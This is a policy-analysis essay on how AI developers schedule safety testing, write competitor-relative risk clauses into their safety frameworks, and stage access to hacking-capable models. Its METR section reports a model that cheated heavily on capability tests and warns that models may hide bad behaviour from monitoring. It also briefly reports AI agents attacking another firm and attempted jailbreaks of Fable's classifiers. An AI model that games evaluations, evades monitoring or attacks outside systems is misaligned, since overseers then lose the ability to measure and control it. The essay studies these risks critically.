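OpenAI's main defense is that automated tests get through more work in less time. A program can put thousands of dangerous requests to a model overnight and grade the answers, which would take human testers weeks. The length of testing is also a poor measure of effort. Microsoft's team used more than 70 experts to test GPT-5 over several weeks, which is more work than one person could do in six months. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its team was not fully independent.

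Another defense is that new models build on old ones that people have already tested and used. OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 from GPT-4o, for instance, and the GPT-4.5 system card reports no significant increase in risk over existing models. If a new version shares most of its predecessor's behavior, testers can concentrate on the differences.

The release model shows roughly how much these two arguments must account for. Suppose a 26-week test used to cut the chance of a serious incident from 4% to 1%. At the same pace, a one-week test would cut it only to about 3.8%. To reach 1% in a week, testing would have to work 26 times as fast, or the model's starting risk would have to be barely more than 1%. If automation made testing five times as fast, a one-week test would also reach 1% for a model with a starting risk of about 1.3%. A starting risk that low is easy to believe for a minor update but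 harder to believe for a model with substantially new abilities.

o3 had such abilities. METR found it more capable than any other public model and ahead of what past trends had predicted. It also had some new faults. On OpenAI's tests for disallowed content it did about as well as its predecessor o1, which supports the argument from inheritance. On a test of questions about people, however, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1, and OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand why. False statements about people are a long way from a catastrophe, but the result shows that a successor can be worse than the model it builds on.

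GPT-4 is the best argument for long tests. One person who worked on it told the Financial Times that testers did not discover some of its dangerous capabilities until two months into testing. Automated tests are good at checking for known dangers, but finding an unexpected one may take people who have time to get to know the model. Those people can then write an automated test for it, so the next model's testers will not need two months to find it. The discovery is therefore a stronger reason to allow time for exploration on each major new model than to repeat the full six months every time.

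Critics also objected that OpenAI ran some tests on "checkpoints", versions saved before training was finished, and then released a later version. OpenAI called the tested and released versions "basically identical". If they were, testing checkpoints is harmless and saves time. A short retest of the released version would show whether OpenAI was right. For o3, the company gave outside testers the final candidates as well as earlier checkpoints.

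More time would not have solved the problem METR faced with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. For its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) received a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. It tried to measure how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR scored the cheating:

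| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other evidence that the model did not reach OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI that improves itself. It also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behavior from OpenAI's monitoring, and that outsiders would need deep access to internal systems, not just pre-release testing, to rule this out. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information, and it advised readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. On this evidence, what testers may examine and publish matters at least as much as how long they have.

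OpenAI has also done more demanding tests when a product called for them. Anyone can download and modify its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI could not recall the model once people had copied it. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model the way an attacker might, to see whether it would cross the framework's danger thresholds. Adler had accused the company of neglecting this kind of test. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. In 2026 OpenAI also paused some training after its own AI agents attacked another firm, as Fortune (2026) reported shortly after the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began. Both decisions show that the company still cared about testing.

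A missing safety report is harder to interpret than a short testing period. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 forum post, alleges that OpenAI did not test GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of its standard model, for safety before release. OpenAI may have judged that its tests of the standard version covered both, or may have run tests it did not publish. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot use the missing report to estimate how much risk the company accepted.

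### Short tests at other companies

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has also given outside testers little time, so the cause of OpenAI's shorter tests may not be specific to OpenAI or its particular rivals. According to the documents that miclchen quotes, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in February 2025. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long.

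The European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, which just about met that figure. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had only eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Tests may be short across the industry because each company hurries when the others do. A simpler explanation is that companies now release models so often that testers have less time for each one. Both could be true, since competition is one reason for frequent releases. Because short tests are common across the industry, it is hard to attribute OpenAI's schedule in any given month to one competitor's launch.

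### The code red of December 2025

OpenAI reacted most clearly to a specific rival after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. Goldman (2025) tied the declaration to Gemini 3. Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told employees to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

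The memo changed priorities, and competition probably changed a launch date too. OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.2, later in December but moved the target date up to 9 December under pressure from competitors, according to techyes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*, apparently a copy of a report in The Verge. The reporter added that OpenAI often moved its release dates because of server capacity, development problems or rivals' announcements.

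GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it was not a direct result of the code red, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Her claim is plausible for the model itself, since the ten days after the code red were too few to build one, and it is consistent with the report that OpenAI moved the release date. At most, the company brought the release forward by about three weeks.

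Those weeks may not have come out of safety testing. Some employees reportedly wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 so that they could develop it further, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025). An unfinished product can still meet the old safety standard. The memo may even have temporarily reduced some risks by delaying work on agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot when they go wrong.

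The evidence of a rival's influence is much stronger for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o or o3, while the evidence of weaker testing is stronger for the two earlier models. Of the three, o3 is the most likely case of OpenAI resetting how much risk it would accept, since insiders blamed competition for its shorter tests and OpenAI dropped a testing requirement the day before its release. Even for o3, nobody has published two decisions in which OpenAI accepted different levels of risk on similar test results. Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, and by mid-December he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025).

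## AI safety policies that make allowance for competitors

The safety framework that OpenAI published the day before it released o3 has a section headed "marginal risk", which sets out when the company may weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. Google planned in private, after ChatGPT's launch, to "recalibrate" its tolerance for risk, whereas OpenAI published its rule in advance. A clause like this lets a company accept more remaining risk once a competitor acts, without changing the text of its policy.

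*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them explicitly or implicitly compared the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models. The brief, from the London research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most detailed criticism of this practice.

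A published clause gives outsiders something to check, which they lacked in the disputes over Bard and o3. It may also make a reset easier, because managers who want to weaken a safeguard can cite an approved procedure.

### What the companies compare

The six policies differed in what they compared and in what the comparison could change. This is how they stood in October 2025:

| Company and version | Comparison | What could change |
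|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rivals' models with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Safeguards required in that area of risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Rivals that have passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar ability with weaker security | Recommended security levels |
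| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would happen without Meta's model | The model's danger rating |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools already available, including models that anyone can download | The model's danger rating |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The model's danger rating |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its allowance for competitors. It must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with "high" or "critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is.

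Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival is a weak condition by itself. If OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective, though 49 dangerous requests in every 100 would then succeed instead of one. The main limit therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase.

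Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework split safety experts. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, and it would now consider releasing one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. The clause itself concerns the strength of safeguards, though this description suggests that a rival's launch could lift a ban on release. A highly capable model with strong safeguards can pose less risk than a weaker model with none. OpenAI responded to Astra's critical rating, for example, by requiring stronger safeguards.

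Google DeepMind narrowed its allowance for competitors during 2025. Its first safety framework, from 2024, did not compare risks with those of competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept a provision for adjusting security levels when public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

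Security here mainly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Comparisons with rivals are easiest to defend for security, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for AI developers appears to allow comparisons with open models for security. It is less clear whether the code allows them for other safeguards.

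Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so the rating depended partly on what other models could do. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide a novice through making the same weapon. An attacker without access to one model would use the other. Taken literally, Meta's test would therefore find neither model critical, although either would be critical if it were the only one. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

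Meta's approach also makes a reset harder to see. OpenAI has to decide to use its clause and then announce it. A company with a test like Meta's makes the comparison every time it assesses a model, so a rival's launch could lower a danger rating without the company invoking an exception or making a separate announcement. This also applies, to a lesser degree, to Microsoft and Amazon, whose wording is vaguer. Amazon's phrase "existing tools", for example, might or might not include a competitor's chatbot.

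### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more often than most companies have revised theirs, and its position on competitors has changed considerably. The first version, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the actor was stopped, in a situation where AI would help with the defense. Even then, Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with a popular product and weak safeguards would not have qualified as an emergency.

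Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, replaced the emergency exception with one that could apply in normal business. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and thereby posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer, a commitment OpenAI later made.

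The clause also covered a rival that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. If two companies had the same rule, each could cite the other's expected progress, and both could lower their safeguards before either had released anything dangerous.

A company can lower its own safety requirements by editing its policy, without using a competitor clause. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards that its policy required for more dangerous models. After the change, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the edit as a minor revision and does not mention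 a competitor. The change may have been sensible, since stopping a skilled insider is very hard.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. It now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk across all its deployed models. Readers found parts of the new text unclear, and in April the company added a sentence in version 3.1 stating that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, "even if not required by the RSP". Anthropic said this had also been true under version 3.0.

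The added sentence is meant to reassure, but it also makes clear that the company may see good reason to pause when its policy does not require it. Staff and outsiders can hold leaders to a rule that requires a pause. Without such a rule, the leaders will decide whether to pause while rivals are launching products.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, in late April, gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, approves Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers are useful for checking any argument about competitors, because a company has an interest in believing that its rivals are careless. A reviewer approved by the trust is better placed than an employee to challenge that belief, but may know no more than Anthropic does about a rival's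 safeguards.

The newest version as of July 2026 was 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. It revised the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons and made smaller changes to how Anthropic updates its risk assessments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend) on claims about the company's own models, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reviewer can test such a claim without knowing anything about competitors. A claim that a company adds little to the risk others already create is much harder to test, because other companies hold much of the evidence.

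### Why a careful company might want such a clause

The main argument for a clause that makes allowance for competitors is that a criminal refused by one chatbot can go to another. OpenAI uses this reasoning, writing that a rival's weak safeguards would limit how much OpenAI's own could reduce risk. Google DeepMind argued more broadly that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

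Safeguards take money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A competitor without such a system could use that computing power to serve customers or develop its next model. If customers move to the competitor, more people end up using the less careful product, and the careful company has less money for safety research and less influence over industry standards. If this happened often enough, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace.

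None of the six frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause. Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters anyway, given what the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky called a "high-stakes, global technology race". OpenAI has since said openly that it wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

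OpenAI did not publish a figure for that cost, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the benefit. But OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors to agree, which is evidence that a leading developer can show some restraint on its own, at least for a short time and after a serious incident.

The commercial argument also leaves out what a company gains from being careful. Williams and colleagues say that customers, business partners and skilled staff may prefer a company they trust, that early safety work prepares it for later regulation, and that a good record protects its reputation if something goes wrong. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that in a world with many capable developers, it matters enormously how each one builds AI, including whether it is willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.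 On that view, one company's restraint still has value when others show less.

One argument for a clause that makes allowance for competitors is that restraint does not reduce misuse, because attackers will switch to a rival. The other is that restraint weakens careful companies, because ordinary customers will switch. A customer may leave because a chatbot is slow or refuses too many harmless questions, while an attacker needs to know that another model will help with a particular crime. Evidence that one group switches is therefore poor evidence that the other will.

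### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break a company's decision to lower its safeguards into three judgments. The company has to show that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. If the company were 80% sure of each judgment, and the three were independent, it would be only 51% sure that all three were correct.

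Even the first step, judging a rival's model, is difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that called for them, even though it had full access to the model. A company may have to judge a rival's model from system cards, research papers and press releases, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps, but a developer may not want to give a competitor full access in the weeks before a launch.

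Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI describes doing the same with some of its own models. This caution is sensible for a company's own models but risky when applied to a rival's, because assuming the worst about the rival's model would help the company justify weakening its own safeguards. When in doubt, a company applying a competitor clause should therefore assume that the rival's model is less dangerous than it looks.

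The rival's safeguards are even harder to judge. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons. Others take effect during training, so an outsider who sees only the model's answers may miss them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies do not seem to have rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards' effectiveness. Bias makes misjudgments more likely, because a company under pressure to launch has reason to overrate its own protections and underrate its competitors'.

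Suppose a company gets both of those judgments right. It still has to predict what people would do if it lowered its safeguards. For deliberate misuse, GovAI's brief identifies several conditions that would have to hold for total risk to stay the same:

- Attackers know about the rival's weaker model. The brief rates this as questionable, since they may simply use the best-known chatbot.
- They can switch to it easily. This is also questionable, because a model that people must download and run themselves can be hard to use.
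- They gain nothing by using both models together. This is unlikely, since one may be good at a step where the other fails.

In the release model, a wrong guess about how many people would switch to a rival can greatly change how long a company tests. Imagine 100 people who would use a company's chatbot to commit a crime. If the chatbot refuses them, 60 switch to a weaker rival and succeed there. Removing the safeguard would then add 40 crimes. A company that counts only those 40 reduces its estimate of the expected loss to 40% of what it was. In the earlier example, this raises the risk it accepts from 1% to 2.5% and shortens testing from 6.9 weeks to about 2.4 weeks.

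If only 20 of the 100 would have switched, the same reasoning justifies a threshold of 1.25% and almost six weeks of testing. In that case, the company has accepted twice the risk it can justify, because it overestimated how many people would switch and cannot easily survey them.

### Harm that grows with the number of users

If a chatbot accidentally gives dangerous health advice or encourages someone to attempt suicide, the people harmed are its own users. Such accidents do not depend on what criminals know about rival products.

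Suppose a small rival has 10 million users and causes one serious harm per million of them each year. A much larger firm has 500 million users and causes 0.1 per million. The larger firm then decides to take the rival's level of care as its baseline:

| Larger firm's policy | Harms per million users | Its harms | Rival's harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its own standard | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
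| Stay slightly safer than the rival | 0.9 | 450 | 10 | 460 |
| Match the rival | 1 | 500 | 10 | 510 |

If the larger firm matches its rival, total harm becomes eight and a half times as high, though the firm could truthfully say its product is no more dangerous than one already on sale. Staying slightly safer than the rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, prevents only 50 of the 450 extra harms.

For accidents of this kind, losing customers is a poor reason for a large company to copy a small one. A defender of the clause could answer that strict safeguards will drive users away, and total harm would rise by 0.9 for every million people who moved from the careful firm to the careless one. But even if all 500 million moved, the total would reach 510, the same as if the firm had matched its rival and kept everyone. If the firm planned to stay slightly safer than its rival instead, about 444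 million people would have to leave before its strict standard did more harm than the relaxed one.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk covers only severe harm, so it might not rule out such a change. OpenAI's example of severe harm in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Hundreds of injuries in separate conversations might not count, even though this kind of harm grows most predictably with the number of users.

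Williams and colleagues think the argument for matching a rival is weakest when the danger is a model escaping human control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two similar models have almost a 2% chance between them, assuming the risks are independent. Escaped models might also interact and make each other more dangerous. A rival's reckless release is therefore a reason for other firms to be more cautious.

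### How small exceptions add up

The industry could become less safe even if every company followed its clause honestly. If there were ten companies in the last example, each would add about one percentage point to the chance of losing control of a model. Each company's managers might reasonably call that small, but the combined chance would be 9.6%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this accumulation "risk creep". GovAI's brief compares it to a frog in slowly heating water, and recommends against treating comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

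Standards could also fall quickly. If several companies use the least careful developer as their baseline, one company that drops its safeguards gives all the others a reason to follow. A company that keeps OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival cannot become the least careful developer, but the minimum it must maintain falls whenever the least careful developer weakens its safeguards further.

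In one part of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, competitors' later releases don't affect the comparison. If OpenAI compared its models with current tools, each new chatbot on the market would make the next one look less dangerous. The fixed baseline applies only to the danger rating, though, and the safeguards that follow from that rating could still vary with what rivals do.

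Other industries also compare risks, but usually to keep safety standards from falling. European transport regulators use a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept weaker maintenance because a competitor had killed more passengers. They found the nearest parallel to the AI clauses in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict outside supervision.

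Courts might not accept the argument either. If a company installs a safeguard and later removes it because a rival has none, it will struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. GovAI's brief gives the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. If judges treated AI companies the same way, a company that discounted its expected losses because of its rivals would have underestimated what an incident could cost it.

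### Has anyone used a clause?

It is not clear that any company has publicly invoked an allowance for competitors. OpenAI's clause should be the easiest to check, because the company promised to acknowledge any use of it. Anthropic promised more vaguely in 2024 to acknowledge the overall level of risk. A company that makes a comparison like Meta's may never announce it.

OpenAI's clause may not last, because the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presented the changes to its safety practices as part of a general tightening of standards. OpenAI's announcement describes stricter monitoring and security but does not mention the clause.

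Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework to rate Astra, so the clause was probably still in force in early September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a further framework in preparation, which would require structured safety arguments before the company continues a major training run. OpenAI has not said whether the rewritten version will keep the clause.

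OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has no clause that makes allowance for competitors, though OpenAI could still consider them when it judges what risk is acceptable. OpenAI must publish its reasons for any material change to the framework within 30 days, so adding such a clause would leave a public record.

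OpenAI's most recent statement on competition, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), suggests that the company opposes matching careless rivals. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also propose that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that nobody pass a limit without showing that enough safeguards exist. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

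That pledge contains no exception for what competitors do. As Constantin noted, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one broke it. A competitor clause is one answer to the last question, and OpenAI has not said whether it would keep to a shared limit after a rival had broken it.

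## Staged access to AI models: GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company can use staged access to release a risky product to a small or vetted group first and to other people later, instead of releasing it to everyone at once or holding it back. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used staged access for models that can find and exploit security flaws in well-protected software.

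When the danger is misuse, it matters who the first users are. Google's waitlist for Bard limited the number of users, but such a limit helps less with a hacking tool, because one criminal could do enormous damage with it. AI companies have therefore given models that could be used for hacking first to organizations they have checked, such as banks and makers of operating systems. A company can also let everyone use a model but withhold part of what it offers, such as its answers about hacking.

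Before a company gives more people access to a model, it should have evidence it lacked at the start, for example that its safeguards withstood determined attacks or that the first users did no harm. The company normally judges this evidence itself, although the US government took part in several decisions in 2026.

Vetted users can also make a later release safer for everyone else. If the people who maintain web browsers and power grids get a hacking model early, they can fix flaws before criminals have a similar tool. Their head start ends when another developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

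In the release model, staged access lowers the cost of delay because the firm earns money from its first customers while the others wait. The firm in the earlier example lost $1 million for each week of delay, tested for 6.9 weeks and accepted a 1% risk. If sales to vetted customers recover half the loss and add little risk, the firm tests for 10.4 weeks before the full release and accepts a 0.5% risk. Staged access also softens the effect of a rival's launch. If the launch triples the cost of delay, the firm tests for 4.9 weeks and accepts a 1.5% risk, compared with 1.4 weeks and 3% without staged access.

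A rival's launch may justify wider access if criminals can now get the same ability elsewhere, but not if the firm is only losing customers. To judge which happened, it helps to know whether the rival's product matched the restricted one and what safeguards the firm had added by the time it widened access.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version and then released larger ones over nine months. The sizes below are numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

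| Date in 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could study a small version while the full one stayed private |
| May | 355 million | It had weighed how easily people could misuse the model and how soon others might copy it |
| 20 August | 774 million | Outside partners had studied the risks, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
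| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own copy of the full-size GPT-2 online on 22 August, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. Other developers published larger models that autumn. OpenAI acknowledged these larger models in November, but said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

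OpenAI could not give GPT-2 a lasting safeguard, because anyone who downloaded the model could alter it. Waiting could only give people time to study misuse and build tools for detecting machine-written text. Once the copy was online, waiting achieved less, since spammers could use the copy instead. The absence of known misuse and the work of outsiders supported a full release. The eleven-week gap between the copy and the full release suggests that OpenAI was not rushing to respond. It was not selling GPT-2, so it lost very little by waiting.

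### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more to lose by waiting when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a few weeks, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access program, said access was restricted because similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and defenders needed to act first.

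Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. Anthropic said it would need safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer models of this class widely, and that it would test the safeguards first on a less dangerous model. It did not say how well they would have to work, so outsiders had no fixed standard for judging the later release of such models.

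In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary, although a company can win publicity by calling its own model too dangerous to sell.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them. The number of discoveries therefore overstates what the head start achieved, because an attacker with a similar model can still find flaws that haven't been repaired.

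### Had rivals caught up with Mythos?

OpenAI responded within weeks. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, through its own program for vetted users. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* rated it below Mythos. OpenAI had made the stronger GPT-5.5 available to the public by the time Anthropic opened a Mythos-class model to everyone in June.

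| Date in 2026 | Access to Mythos-class models | What OpenAI had released |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations | No equivalent |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations | GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users |
| 9 June | The public, with hacking and biology restricted | GPT-5.5, to the public |
| 12 June | No public access, after a US government order | GPT-5.5 still available |
| 1 July | The public again | GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners |
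| 6 October | Three levels of access for vetted security staff | GPT-6 Astra, in phases since September |

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview on attacks that started inside simulated company networks with no defenders. Mythos completed the attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, Mythos would still lead by that much nearly one time in five by chance. But Mythos also completed a second attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had probably not caught up, but it was close enough to weaken the case for secrecy.

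Anthropic did not think its competitors had caught up either. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That forecast was a good reason to equip defenders quickly, but it does not explain the public release a week later, because the public version did not give defenders the hacking abilities they needed.

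### From "yet to develop" to "robust enough" in a week

On 9 June Anthropic released the model under two names. It gave the vetted organizations Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it needed highly robust safeguards against misuse, which it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". It now said its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Dianne Penn, who manages research products at the company, told Nolan that it was releasing Fable because it felt more confident in its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

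The change is less sudden than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards must have existed on 2 June. The company may have been waiting for results, or it may have meant that it lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise, a combination it had called a major challenge.

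Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise. For the time being, the classifiers passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the release model, a firm in a hurry accepts more risk. Anthropic appears to have saved time partly by accepting a less useful product, which is much safer.

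The tests mostly support the claim that the safeguards were ready. An outside bug bounty, which paid people to look for weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing, and a more cautious company might have given it time to finish.

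Anthropic also had commercial reasons to open access. Nolan noted that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, and a model that only 200 organizations can use earns less than one on general sale. Computing capacity may also have influenced access, since a company short of servers has reason to restrict a model whether or not it is dangerous. Fable cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic planned to remove it from standard subscriptions after two weeks because it could not predict demand.

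New safeguards are the best-supported explanation for how access widened, since the product Anthropic released to the public differed from the one it had held back. Competition may help explain why Anthropic wanted the release so soon. No published document shows that Anthropic lowered its standard for Mythos-class models after a rival's launch, but such a change would be hard to detect without a pass mark from April for comparison.

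### Restrictions by the US government

Anthropic could not set the pace of wider access alone. That spring the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 organizations to the Mythos program, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The objection may have delayed wider access, but in June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic carried out an expansion twice as large as the one the White House had opposed.

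On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using both new models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said the example it reviewed had revealed only minor flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

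That is an argument about marginal risk. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". The comparison is reasonable for the jailbreak in question, but it is less informative about the capabilities a better jailbreak might expose, since the underlying model was stronger than its competitors.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). These commitments concern future conduct, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed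 in the models or its policies. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Fable had become safer during its 18 days offline.

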